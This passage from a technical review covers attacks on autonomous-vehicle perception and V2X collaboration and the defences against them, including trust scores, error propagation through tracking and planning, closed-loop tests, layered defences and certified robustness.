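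The tests used open-source research software and gave the attacker full access to the perception model. Such access is realistic if all participants use the same model, since the attacker would have a copy. However, commercial systems may have defences that outsiders don't know about.

### Trust scores

A vehicle can also use a participant's past behaviour to decide how far to trust it. One common method counts how often its reports agree with other evidence:

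trust = α / (α + β)

Here α counts agreements and β counts disagreements. Both usually start above zero, so one report does not decide the score. The score is weak against a participant that tells the truth about almost everything and lies about one object.

Suppose α and β both start at 1, and a car reports 20 objects in each of 10 frames. It is right about 19 of them and wrong about the same one every time. After these 190 agreements and 10 disagreements, its trust score is 191/202, or about 0.95. Watching it for longer doesn't help, because the true reports accumulate along with the false ones. If the receiver scores the disputed object separately, that score is 1/12, or about 0.08.

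*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence built on this idea. The defence keeps a general score for each participant and also screens for repeated disagreements about a particular object. When it finds them, it starts a separate score for that participant and object, and the participant's overall trust is capped at its lowest separate score. The table compares this defence with an earlier method, MATE, which pools the evidence about all objects. The tests used simulated traffic with three to five vehicles sharing finished detections and one attacker lying about a single object.

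| Lie | Attackers flagged, pooled score | Honest vehicles flagged, pooled score | Attackers flagged, separate scores | Honest vehicles flagged, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real object | 97.2% | 14.5% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Reporting a false object | 11.4% | 10.1% | 100% | 5.6% |

The pooled score detected slightly more attackers who hid a real object, but it flagged about four times as many honest vehicles. It was almost useless against false objects. When vehicles shared features instead of finished detections, the new method flagged 49% to 88% of attackers who targeted one object, depending on the attack.

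The method excludes a participant's own reports from the evidence used to judge that participant. When Liu and colleagues included them and left the threshold unchanged, the attacker's reports in effect helped to confirm themselves, and the detection rate fell from 90.3% to 5.5% for hidden objects and from 100% to zero for false ones.

The method needs time to collect evidence, so it offers no guarantee against very brief attacks. It also needs more than one honest observer, because otherwise two equally trusted vehicles may contradict each other and leave the receiver with no good reason to believe either.

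Another weakness of trust scores is the assumption that a vehicle that disagrees with the others is probably at fault. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, showed that an attacker can exploit this assumption by causing honest vehicles to disagree, without compromising any vehicle or sending a falsified message. In tests on simulated and real recordings, defences flagged or suppressed the targeted honest vehicle in up to 88% of scenarios. Losing this reliable source reduced the group's average precision at detecting objects by up to 6 percentage points.

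One proposed partial remedy is for each vehicle to mark the areas where its own perception is doubtful, so that disagreements there do not affect trust scores. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35–100%. However, a defence sensitive enough to catch a subtly false message will also react to genuine differences in what vehicles perceive.

### Consensus and colluding participants

A vehicle can also look for a group whose data agree, rather than scoring each participant. ROBOSAC, a defence reviewed in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), picks random groups of participants and compares each group's combined result with what the receiving vehicle perceives alone. This can expose an attacker who corrupts much of the scene, but it is poor at detecting a single false object, which hardly changes the overall agreement. In the tests of separate trust scores, Liu and colleagues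 found that ROBOSAC rejected fewer than 6% of attackers, only slightly more than the share of honest vehicles it rejected.

Colluding participants make an honest group harder to find. If a car has five collaborators and picks two at random, the chance that both are honest is 60% with one attacker among the five, 30% with two and 10% with three. The attackers may also support one another's reports, so agreement within a group is no longer evidence that the group is honest.

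*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) proposes a method that trusts no vehicle in advance and estimates the number of attackers as it collects evidence. However, the limit on how many sensors can report false data also applies to vehicles.

Researchers have done little testing of attackers who work together. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that adding a second attacker reduced their defence's detection rate by about 5 percentage points. In the 2026 study by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, a second attacker made the attack noticeably more effective and a third added little, but the attackers acted independently. The 2023 study dismisses an attacker who controls every car around the victim on a busy road as impractical and expensive. That is reasonable for a city centre at rush hour, but less so for a quiet road where only two other cars are sharing data.

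In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many false identities, which can look like several cars independently reporting the same thing. Certificates make this harder because outsiders can't issue their own. But one car may hold several valid certificates, so a receiver should not count each certificate as a separate car.

### How much this matters today

Few vehicles use collaborative perception yet, and V2X is still at an early stage in the United States. The telecoms regulator has approved cellular V2X in the 5.9 GHz band and will phase out DSRC over two years (Flaherty, *Farewell DSRC as US finally adopts 5.9GHz for 5G V2X*). The Federal Highway Administration has awarded nearly $60 million for V2X projects in several states (RCR Wireless, *DoT releases national V2X plan*). The advocacy group ITS America still lists regulatory barriers among its priorities for 2026 (*V2X & Connected Transportation*).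 Even a car with a V2X radio may broadcast only its own position and speed, not what its sensors detect.

The objection is right about the present danger, since nobody in these studies attacked a commercial vehicle in traffic. Most of the evidence comes from simulated data and a small circle of researchers. Qingzhao Zhang co-wrote the 2023 study, the 2026 study of small errors and both papers on trust, and all four used the simulated data set OPV2V or a version of it. Independent tests on other data would make the detection rates much more convincing.

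Low uptake is less reassuring about the next few years because, although it means fewer targets, it also leaves fewer honest participants to check a message against. A car that meets only one other participant cannot check that participant's claim about the space behind the van with anyone else, so both map comparison and trust scores fail. Developers already have standard formats for sharing detected objects, which SAE International published in 2022 and ETSI in 2023, but the current European reporting standard still has no specific format for reporting that such an object was false.

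## How an error spreads from one component to the vehicle's behaviour

A false object does harm only when it changes how the vehicle drives, whether another car reported the object or the vehicle's own camera detected it. Many attack studies measure only how often a detector is wrong, and leave the tracker, the planner and the brakes out of the test.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 40 metres away, and its detector processes 10 frames a second. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, the car moves one metre before the next frame, and the tracker keeps the pedestrian on its list in the meantime, so the car's behaviour doesn't change. If the detector missed the pedestrian for three seconds, the car would be only 10 metres away when the detector picked them up, which is about the distance it needs to stop.

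*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) measured the gap between fooling a model and affecting the vehicle, for attacks that hide objects such as stop signs and pedestrians. It tested three published attacks on four popular detectors, with the rest of the driving system included, and identified limitations that kept the attacks from strongly affecting the vehicle. It also proposed an attack designed for the whole system, so the gap may not last. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that there is little research on why some attacks on a model never cause the vehicle to fail.

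A system's memory can affect whether a detection error changes the vehicle's behaviour. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial systems and found that they commonly remember a sign until the vehicle has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed every time the system could detect the sign. An attack with an independent 90% chance of success at each of 20 such moments would hide the sign throughout only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). But the same memory would preserve a false sign that the system had detected only once.

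### A graph of how errors spread

In their 2025 review of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues draw the route from an attack to its consequences as a System Error Propagation Graph. It has three kinds of node:

- An **attack node** is the first thing the attacker changes, such as the signal that reaches a sensor.
- An **error node** is something wrong inside the system, such as a false object or a wrong position.
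- An **impact node** is a physical consequence, such as a collision, hard braking or leaving the road.

The graph is G = (V, T), where V is the set of nodes and T is the set of transitions between them. A transition can start from several nodes at once, so the graph can show, for example, that an object disappears from the fused result only if the camera and the LiDAR both miss it.

Each transition has a condition that must hold for the error to continue. Many conditions depend on three attributes of the error:

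| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker cannot control the error | The error is targeted but uncertain | The attacker controls the error reliably |
| Continuity | It affects one frame | It affects several frames, but not consistently | It affects every frame |
| Intensity | It looks like an ordinary fault, or nobody can observe it | It is noticeable but has limited effect | It is much larger than an ordinary fault |

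Other attributes record how close to the vehicle the error appears, whether the vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time. An error normally passes its attributes on to the next error, but a component can raise or lower them. Where the attributes are too crude, the graph includes a plain-language comment, such as "depends on scenarios".

The graph contains no probabilities, so an engineer can't use it to estimate how likely a collision is. It is more useful for finding where to put a defence. Preventing one of the conditions on a route blocks that route completely, although the error may reach the same impact by other routes.

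The review covers 121 papers published between 2015 and 2025. Two specialists drew each graph separately and then agreed on a single version. The review excludes network attacks, so its graphs don't cover the false V2X messages that can also reach a planner.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues then asked 15 experts in vehicle security to each assess the graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, including the routes and their conditions. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. This criticism is fair, because the method uses three levels and no probabilities.

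This is good evidence that the graphs summarise the papers accurately, but much weaker evidence that they predict what would happen on a road. An expert who knows a paper can confirm what it reported, but not whether the attack would work on another vehicle. The assessment also covered little more than a third of the attack categories.

### Following one false detection

Suppose the neural network that processes the camera images reports an obstacle 30 metres ahead that does not exist. The tracker accepts an object only if it appears in at least three of the last five frames, which is a simpler rule than real trackers use. If the false obstacle appears in only one frame, the tracker discards it and the planner never receives it. If it appears in every frame, the tracker accepts it on the third and the planner may brake.

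This rule works very well against random errors. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of containing the false obstacle, the chance of it appearing in at least three of five frames is about 1 in 100,000. But if something makes the obstacle appear in 90% of frames, that chance is over 99%. So a low error rate in ordinary driving is weak evidence of how the tracker would handle a deliberate, persistent error.

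A defender can look for a condition to break at each step:

| Step | The error continues if | A defence could |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to sensor | The sensor accepts the false signal | Reject signals that are physically implausible |
| Sensor to detection | The network interprets the data as an obstacle | Make the network less sensitive to altered data |
| Detection to fused result | The camera outweighs the other sensors | Require support from another sensor |
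| Fused result to track | The obstacle appears in enough frames | Check whether it moves and changes size as a real object would |
| Track to plan | The obstacle is on the car's path, or prediction puts it there | Check the prediction against the object's earlier movement |
| Plan to braking | Nothing corrects the plan | Slow gently, if there is room, while collecting more evidence |

Each of these defences has a drawback. Requiring more frames, for instance, would also delay the response to a real pedestrian. The table also applies only to false obstacles. If the attack hid a real obstacle, requiring support from a second sensor would make the vehicle more likely to miss it.

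### How later components damp or amplify errors

Tracking damps brief errors, but it can also turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. In the example, a false obstacle that appeared in three of every five frames would reach the planner as a steady object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore have a rule that tracking can raise an error's continuity from medium to high.

Prediction amplifies errors in a different way, by extending them into the future. If the tracker's estimate of an object's position is wrong by e metres and its estimate of the object's velocity is wrong by v metres per second, in the same direction, then a simple prediction h seconds ahead is wrong by

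e + h × v

An error of 0.3 metres in position and 1 metre per second in velocity makes the position predicted for four seconds ahead wrong by 4.3 metres. That is more than the width of a typical lane, so a car staying in its own lane could appear to be moving into the vehicle's path. An object too far away to matter now can cause braking if the system predicts that it will soon be close.

Some real systems make more complex predictions. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's past path before predicting its next movement, which reduces the effect of small errors. Earlier studies attacked a neural network that Apollo uses only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo's prediction depends mainly on the lanes, so an attack that works on the network alone might have no effect on most roads.

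How much harm an error causes also depends on the situation the planner faces. An undetected obstacle directly ahead, or a large error in the car's estimate of its own position, can easily lead to a dangerous plan. Other errors cause harm only in particular scenes. For example, the danger of a late detection depends on how fast the two vehicles are approaching each other. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also point out that studies of misread traffic signs usually use stop signs because the consequence is obvious, so there is less evidence about other signs.

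### Why a position error reaches so many components

An error in the car's own position is unusually good at spreading, because detection, prediction and planning may all use the same estimate. The tracker calculates where an object is on the map by adding the object's measured offset to the car's estimated position:

object's position = car's estimated position + measured offset

An error in the car's estimated position shifts every detected object on the map by the same amount. The error cancels when the planner calculates the distance from the car to an obstacle, because both have shifted, but not when it compares the obstacle's position with that of a lane or crossing on the map.

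A changing position error also makes stationary objects appear to move. If the position estimate drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, every parked car appears to move sideways at that speed. The prediction component may then extend this false movement several seconds into the future. This helps to explain how a position error of less than a metre could produce the false prediction in Zhang, Luo and colleagues' test on recorded drives. A check for apparent movement in fixed objects, such as buildings, might reveal the drift.

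*Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025) provides closed-loop evidence of how far such errors can spread. Roberts used a simulation of iseAuto, a self-driving shuttle that runs Autoware, to challenge the assumption that the steering sensor reports the true steering angle. Roberts ran each set of conditions 100 times, for about 1,900 runs in all.

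The false steering data made the position estimate drift or jump, even though nobody had altered the LiDAR data. The planner then chose a new path based on the wrong position, which interrupted whatever the shuttle was doing. In the worst runs on a straight road, the shuttle strayed more than 8 metres from its intended path.

The table gives the share of runs in which the shuttle broke at least one safety rule. Each disturbance lasted for 10 metres of driving.

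| Manoeuvre | No attack | Weakest disturbance | Strongest disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Overtaking | 1% | 18% | 39% |
| Crossing an intersection | 3% | 15% | 28% |

The weakest disturbance caused violations in 18% of the overtaking runs but none on the straight road. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because passing within half a metre of another vehicle counted as a violation and the straight road had no other vehicles. But under the same disturbance, the shuttle also failed to complete 7% of the overtaking runs and 8% of the intersection runs, while it completed all the straight ones. Testing only on an empty road would have made the shuttle seem safer than it was.

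In a separate set of simulations, Roberts falsified the position directly, by up to a metre, while the vehicle was overtaking. The vehicle steered sharply and changed lanes repeatedly, and some runs ended in a collision. So a small position error can affect driving as well as predictions, at least in this software.

Roberts recommends checking the steering data against a physical model of the sensor before the error reaches the planner. A second controller that used the same sensor data would help less, because it might make the same mistake.

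### Module tests and closed-loop tests

A module test gives a component recorded or altered data and scores its output. Unlike in a closed-loop test, the output does not affect the next input.

If an error turns a car one degree away from its lane at 10 metres per second, the car drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres a second, or nearly 0.9 metres in five seconds. A test on recorded images would miss this drift, because every new image would still show the road from the centre of the lane. Module tests can also exaggerate the danger, because a car driving in a closed loop may be able to correct its mistake.

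Closed-loop evidence on end-to-end systems is still limited. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. It disturbed only the camera images and used no knowledge of the systems' internals. This tested whether a model trained on several kinds of sensor could still drive when one of them was unreliable.

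The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. The ranges below cover different strengths and frequencies of each disturbance.

| Camera images | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 74.2 |
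| Blurred | 0.1 to 36 | 1.5 to 70 |
| Altered to suggest false objects | 1.1 to 60 | 35 to 70 |
| Distorted by coloured strips | 0.3 to 100 | 12.6 to 100 |

The lowest scores do not all reflect the same kind of failure. Transfuser scored below 1 both when every image was blurred and when every image had the strongest coloured distortion. With blurring, it completed 65% of the route but was a danger to everyone nearby, and its penalty was so severe that it must have committed at least ten infractions. With the coloured distortion, it got stuck after about 3 metres with no recorded infractions and was mainly an obstruction.

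The results in between are hard to interpret. Interfuser scored 100 under 3 of the 18 attack conditions, higher than its score with normal images. Distorting the images presumably doesn't improve driving, so chance must account for some of the variation on this single route. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important at that moment. The results are good evidence that camera errors can pass through an end-to-end system and cause collisions, but not enough to estimate reliably how often this happens.

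End-to-end systems also perform worse in difficult traffic, even when their sensor data are correct. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two other models, UniAD and VAD, in closed-loop simulations based on more than 500 recorded traffic scenes. Their performance fell notably when other vehicles cut in, merged abruptly or braked without warning. Attack studies therefore need to run the same scenes without the attack. Otherwise, researchers may blame the attack for a crash that the model would have had anyway.

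Closed-loop tests also have gaps. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in a simulator, the other road users do not react to the car under test. If the test car stops suddenly, the car behind may hit it even though a human driver would have braked. The collision rate in such a test is therefore only a rough guide to the rate on real roads.

### Whether removing interfaces removes checks

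An end-to-end model has fewer hand-offs between modules, so there are fewer obvious places to add a check. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues warn in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that such a model also blurs the boundaries between perception, planning and control, which allows attacks that span all three.

Some checks are harder to add to an end-to-end system. In a modular system, a check can flag a tracked pedestrian moving at 60 metres per second, because the tracker outputs a speed. The parts of an end-to-end model exchange latent features, which are numbers with no agreed meaning. Sahu and colleagues note that many existing attack detectors need boxes around objects or classification scores, which these models may not provide.

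But the inputs and outputs are still available. Sahu and colleagues built a detector that works without access to the driving model. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras, and compares each view with its previous frame. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of three disturbances. This perfect score should be treated with some caution, because the detector had trained on the same three disturbances and the attacker did not adapt to it. Two other methods, which looked for unusual images without learning the disturbances in advance, recognised blur but could not reliably separate the other two disturbances from normal images. So input checks can work well for disturbances the developer expects, but there is much less reason to trust them with new ones.

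Interfuser has a safety controller that limits the model's driving commands. Sahu and colleagues credit it with making Interfuser less vulnerable than Transfuser, although the two systems differ in other ways. The controller also made the car stop unnecessarily, so Interfuser ran out of time on the normal route.

A developer could restore some of the missing checks by training the model to report objects and speeds alongside its driving commands. This would help engineers find faults, but the model might report a pedestrian correctly and still ignore them when choosing a path. A check on the report would then miss the error.

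*Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, found that prediction and planning modules did not validate the data they received from perception. In its physical tests, misleading perception data led to wrong predictions and then to hazardous plans. The thesis proposes checking whether an object's state, especially the direction it faces, stays consistent from frame to frame. A modular design makes this check easy to add but does not guarantee that developers will add it.

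### How hard these attacks are on a road

There are good reasons to be sceptical of many of the published attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that many studies assume white-box knowledge and that black-box versions are usually weaker. One attack in their review needed the target vehicle's own LiDAR data, which a stranger is unlikely to have. In another study, certain LiDARs failed to detect an object at distances down to 5 metres, but the effect weakened as the vehicle approached, when a collision became more likely. Newer LiDARs also have protections that the sensors in some earlier experiments lacked.

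These difficulties compound when an attack has to get past several components. If an error has an 80% chance of getting past each of five independent steps, it reaches the vehicle's behaviour only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the steps may not be independent. For example, a scene in which the camera dominates the fused result may also be one in which the planner has little time to recover.

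The argument against the sceptics is that an unreliable attack can still be dangerous. An object at the roadside can affect every vehicle that passes, so even a low success rate could eventually cause an accident. Attackers may also need less knowledge of the system than it seems. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* found that nearly every attack it reviewed required no prior knowledge. It concentrates on attacks tested on the whole system, which may explain why its findings differ from those of the broader review.

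Disruption is also easier to cause than a particular crash, because it requires less precision. Roberts describes a real case in which false satellite signals caused a self-driving vehicle to lose its position near the port of a capital city. The signals also affected other GPS equipment, and the interference came and went for months. Roberts reports no collision, and nothing suggests that anyone was targeting the vehicle.

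## What each layer of defence can check, and how the layers combine

An error has to pass through several components before it changes how a vehicle drives, so developers have several chances to stop it. But each defence can check only the data it receives. A LiDAR that rejects false laser pulses cannot detect a false radio message saying the road is clear, and a valid signature on that message does not show that it is true.

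Zhang, Luo and colleagues sort defences against sensor attacks by where they interrupt the spread of an error. The table adds network defences, which their review excludes, to their main groups. Their review also covers sensor fusion and collaboration between vehicles, which count here as consistency checks because both compare sources.

| Defence | Data it uses | What it assumes | What it can miss |
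|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor hardening | The raw signal | A false signal differs physically from a true one | A real object with a deceptive shape or pattern |
| Authentication | Keys and signatures | Whoever holds the key is honest and well informed | A false statement with a valid signature |
| Intrusion detection | Network traffic | An attack disturbs the normal pattern of messages | A false reading that a deceived sensor sends in the normal way |
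| Robust models | The model's inputs | The attacker changes the inputs only within certain limits | Larger changes, or changes of another kind |
| Consistency checks | Several sources, or one source over time | At least one source is right | An error that all the sources share |
| Runtime monitoring | Plans and commands | A dangerous plan breaks a rule | A sensible plan based on false data |

### Sensors and networks

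The sensor is the earliest place to stop a false signal. Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, and some radars vary their frequency, which helps distinguish their own echoes from other signals. Suppose a LiDAR used one of 100 possible patterns for each pulse and ignored any return that did not match. An attacker guessing the pattern would be right about 1% of the time, and the few false points accepted would look more like noise than a car. For satellite positioning, developers can compare several receivers or check the signal against an inertial sensor.

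These defences do not work against a deceptive object in the road, because its echoes are genuine reflections of the LiDAR's own pulses. A camera only receives light, so it has no pattern of its own to recognise. Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that each defence protects one kind of sensor and that stronger or adaptive spoofing can defeat it. Researchers have already published attacks on the newer LiDARs.

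On the network, authentication stops outsiders from posing as a legitimate sender. An intrusion detection system looks for unusual traffic, which makes it useful on CAN, where messages carry no authentication. If a wheel speed sensor normally sends 100 messages a second, a simple count will reveal any extra messages from an intruder. Counting won't reveal an intruder who changes the values inside existing messages, so the detector has to check for inconsistencies, such as the reported speed rising while the car brakes hard.

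*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a dissertation from Virginia Tech, presents CANShield, a tool for detecting these subtler changes. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data. An autoencoder usually rebuilds unfamiliar data badly, so a large error is a warning sign. But if a false satellite signal causes the GNSS receiver to calculate the wrong position, the receiver still sends that position in genuine messages at the normal rate, and traffic on the car's internal network may look normal.

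### Making learned models harder to fool

In adversarial training, developers add deliberately altered examples to a model's training data. This can make the model more robust, but Zhou, Wu and colleagues warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) that the method takes a lot of computing and that the model can still fail against a new kind of attack.

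Their own experiment shows why adding a second sensor does not remove the need for robust models. They disturbed recorded nuScenes camera data in eight ways and radar data in three, then tested five networks that combine the two sensors. Even moderate camera disturbances badly reduced the networks' accuracy at detecting objects or estimating distance. The radar disturbances did much less damage, probably because the networks rely heavily on the camera's dense data and filter the sparse radar points.

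Zhou, Wu and colleagues recommend estimating how reliable each sensor is, comparing the sensors, adjusting their influence and switching away from any that is badly degraded. These principles are sensible, but they tested them by disturbing only one sensor at a time, so the study provides no evidence about what would happen if both sensors were wrong.

### What a certificate guarantees

Most defences are empirical, which means that they worked against the attacks someone tried. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about attacks that nobody has tried. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on one family of certified models, defines it as a guarantee that no change below a stated size can move the model's output outside a set tolerance. For a model f that assigns a label to an input x, the guarantee is

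f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ r

where x′ is the altered input, D measures the size of the change and r is the certified limit. The guarantee applies to one input at a time. A certificate for one image of a crossing does not cover the next image, let alone every crossing.

A certificate of stability also does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) call a prediction certifiably stable if no permitted change can alter it, and certifiably robust only if it is also correct. If a model mistakes a pedestrian for a pole, that prediction could still be certified as stable.

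A common way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can only shift the vote by a limited amount. For Gaussian noise and a majority vote, the limit is

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of the vote that the winning answer receives, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. In practice, the software uses a cautious estimate of p from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

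If σ is 0.25 and the winning answer receives 90% of the vote, r is about 0.32. Suppose the input is a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and D is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The certificate then covers a change of 0.032 to each of 100 pixels, which a person would struggle to notice. Turning those pixels from black to white is a change of size 10, about 30 times the limit, so a certificate like this offers little protection against a bold sticker.

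Other certificates cover large changes to a small part of the image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that mask different parts of an image and compare the resulting predictions. For images that meet their conditions, these methods guarantee a warning whenever a patch of the kind they cover causes a harmful error. The warning does not necessarily identify what was really there.

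### Certificates for several sensors

Certifying each sensor separately does not protect against an attack on both. Suppose a system reports an obstacle when its camera and LiDAR scores add up to more than 1, and both scores are 0.8. If each certificate guarantees that an attack can lower that sensor's score by at most 0.5, an attack on one sensor leaves the total at 1.1 or more, and the system still reports the obstacle. An attack on both sensors can lower the total to 0.6, so the system misses the obstacle even though neither score fell by more than its limit.

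In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that this problem affects randomised smoothing in general. They developed a joint certificate for inputs of different types and tested it on tabular data and on a filter for harmful combinations of text and images. Their results don't guarantee the robustness of a driving system, but the warning about separate certificates applies directly to a camera and a LiDAR.

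Wang and colleagues built a joint certificate for cases where an attacker can change a limited number of elements, such as pixels, in every input. Their method repeatedly picks a small random sample of elements from each input, runs the model on each sample and takes a vote. If the attacker has changed only a few elements, most samples will contain none of them.

One test used KITTI road scenes, in which the model had to label each pixel as road or not road. Each scene had a camera image and a depth image of about 466,000 pixels each, and the method sampled 9,000 pixels from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image. If an attacker changed 10 pixels in each image, about 81% of the samples would contain no altered pixels. If the attacker changed 100 in each, about 11% would. Under these settings, the theorem cannot give a guarantee beyond about 30 altered pixels in each image, even if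 the vote is unanimous. The certificate is valid for an attack on both sensors, but a small object in the road could easily affect more than 30 pixels in each image.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certified networks against a change closer to real driving, in which a car ahead turns or changes its distance within a set range. This alters the camera image and the LiDAR data together. For each scene, one certificate guarantees that a network detects the car with at least 80% confidence at every angle or distance in the range. Another guarantees that the network's predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

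The table gives the share of 62 simulated scenes in which each certificate held for two networks that combine a camera and LiDAR.

| Network | Possible movement of the car ahead | Detection certified | Position certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | Turns by up to 10° | 88.7% | 100% |
| CLOCs | Turns by up to 30° | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| CLOCs | 10 to 15 metres away | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Turns by up to 10° | 100% | 0% |
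| FocalsConv | Turns by up to 30° | 100% | 0% |
| FocalsConv | 10 to 15 metres away | 0% | 0% |

FocalsConv had a perfect certified detection rate when the car turned, but its certified rate for placing the car correctly was zero. A planner needs both detection and correct placement. A network can still succeed when its certified rate is zero. When Huang and colleagues searched for the worst angle up to 10°, the smoothed version of FocalsConv placed the car correctly in every scene.

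The certificates hold with 95% confidence and depend on an assumption about how smoothly the sensor data change as the car moves, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment. They cover an ordinary car that turns or moves, but not one with a deceptive shape. The images were only 64 by 87 pixels. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that process text and other inputs, argues that certification fits individual perception components best and that certifying a whole system that combines inputs is still difficult, and the driving results suggest much the same.

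### Checking the data against physics, and the plan against rules

A consistency check looks for data that could not all be true, so it doesn't need to recognise a particular attack. For example, a real car blocks the LiDAR's pulses, so there should be a gap in the point cloud behind it. If the point cloud contains both a solid car and the road surface directly behind it, one of the two is probably false.

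When two sensors measure the distance to the same object, the check has to allow for ordinary error and for movement between the measurements:

|d_A − d_B| ≤ ε_A + ε_B + v × Δt

Here d_A and d_B are the distances, ε_A and ε_B are the largest normal errors, v is the object's speed relative to the car and Δt is the time between the measurements. With errors of 0.1 and 0.3 metres, a speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 0.05 seconds, the sensors can differ by up to 1.4 metres without either being faulty. A check that ignored the delay would raise constant false alarms. Better clocks would make the check more sensitive.

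A defence can also check timing. The Virginia Tech dissertation covers DejaVu, the attack that makes a fusion system combine data from different moments, and presents a defence called Aion. Aion compares how the data from the two sensors change over time, using dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to find its best match with another. If the best match requires a shift in time, one sensor's data may be late. According to the dissertation, Aion detects these delays effectively and limits their effect.

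Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain that consistency checks work because many attackers can't control an error precisely or sustain it from frame to frame. The checks work best outdoors, where there is plenty to compare. They still need something trustworthy to compare with, and *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) points out that cross-checking sensors assumes some of them are not compromised.

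Runtime monitoring is the last check before the vehicle acts. While the car is driving, software checks plans and commands against rules, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles or a maximum rate of steering. If a plan breaks a rule, the monitor can correct the plan or switch to a simpler controller. This defence could be relevant to all 34 categories of attack in Zhang, Luo and colleagues' review, because it does not depend on how the error began.

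The same breadth also makes monitoring weaker. The review concludes that it is only effective against large or persistent deviations. If the car brakes smoothly for an obstacle that does not exist, the plan follows every rule and the monitor does not flag it. To detect the error, the monitor would need its own evidence about the road, which would make it a consistency check as well.

### Why evidence has to cross the layers

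The case for comparing evidence across layers has four steps:

1. Every defence uses only part of the available data, so it has blind spots.
2. An attacker who knows the defences can choose a blind spot.
3. False data that look normal in one layer may conflict with data in another.
4. A vehicle should therefore compare evidence across layers as well as defend each one.

A layer of defence can have blind spots. Bulusu gives the example of a controller that tolerates noisy readings but fails when they arrive late. A monitor that confirms software is running its proper instructions will not stop a false signal from reaching a sensor. Improving either one would not give it the data it lacks.

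Attackers may not be able to choose freely among the blind spots. Someone at the roadside may be able to place an object in view of a car but have no access to its internal network. An intruder on the network may be unable to affect what the LiDAR detects. A weak defence therefore matters most if attackers can reach the component it protects. But developers rarely know in advance who will attack, so they cannot safely leave a whole layer undefended.

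Adding more defences is not enough, because some attacks don't look suspicious in any single layer. A message about a stopped car may have a valid signature and plausible contents, and a LiDAR scan of an empty road may be equally plausible. The conflict appears only when the software compares the two. The defences across all three layers that Liao and colleagues call for therefore require more than a separate product for each layer.

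Comparing sensor data with reports from other vehicles is not enough, however. If every sensor misses a deceptive object and no other vehicle reports it, all the sources indicate that the road is clear.

### When defences share an assumption

Defences that share an assumption can fail together, just as sensors can when their failures have a common cause. If three checks each miss 20% of attacks independently, 0.8% of attacks get past all three. If half of each check's misses come from an assumption that all three share, more than 10% of attacks get past them all.

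A check of a radio message, a check against the map and a monitor that enforces the edge of the lane all use the car's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is 3 metres wrong, all three may give the wrong result. Checks that compare a camera with a LiDAR assume that an attacker cannot affect both. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) provides evidence against this assumption, with a single object that degraded both camera-only and camera-LiDAR detectors. Li and colleagues report that Hallyburton and colleagues' LiDAR attack compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, with and without a camera, and evaded existing defences.

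The objection is a good argument against judging a system by how many defences it has, as it was for sensors. Cross-layer checks can still be useful, and developers can choose them better by listing what each check depends on and looking for dependencies that appear more than once. A lane-line check is more useful alongside LiDAR matching than a second program that matches the same LiDAR data, even if the second program is more accurate.

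Some assumptions are hard to avoid. All the defences may depend on the same computer, clock or power supply. Developers can separate these too, but at some point the extra hardware costs more than it is worth, and a common weakness remains.

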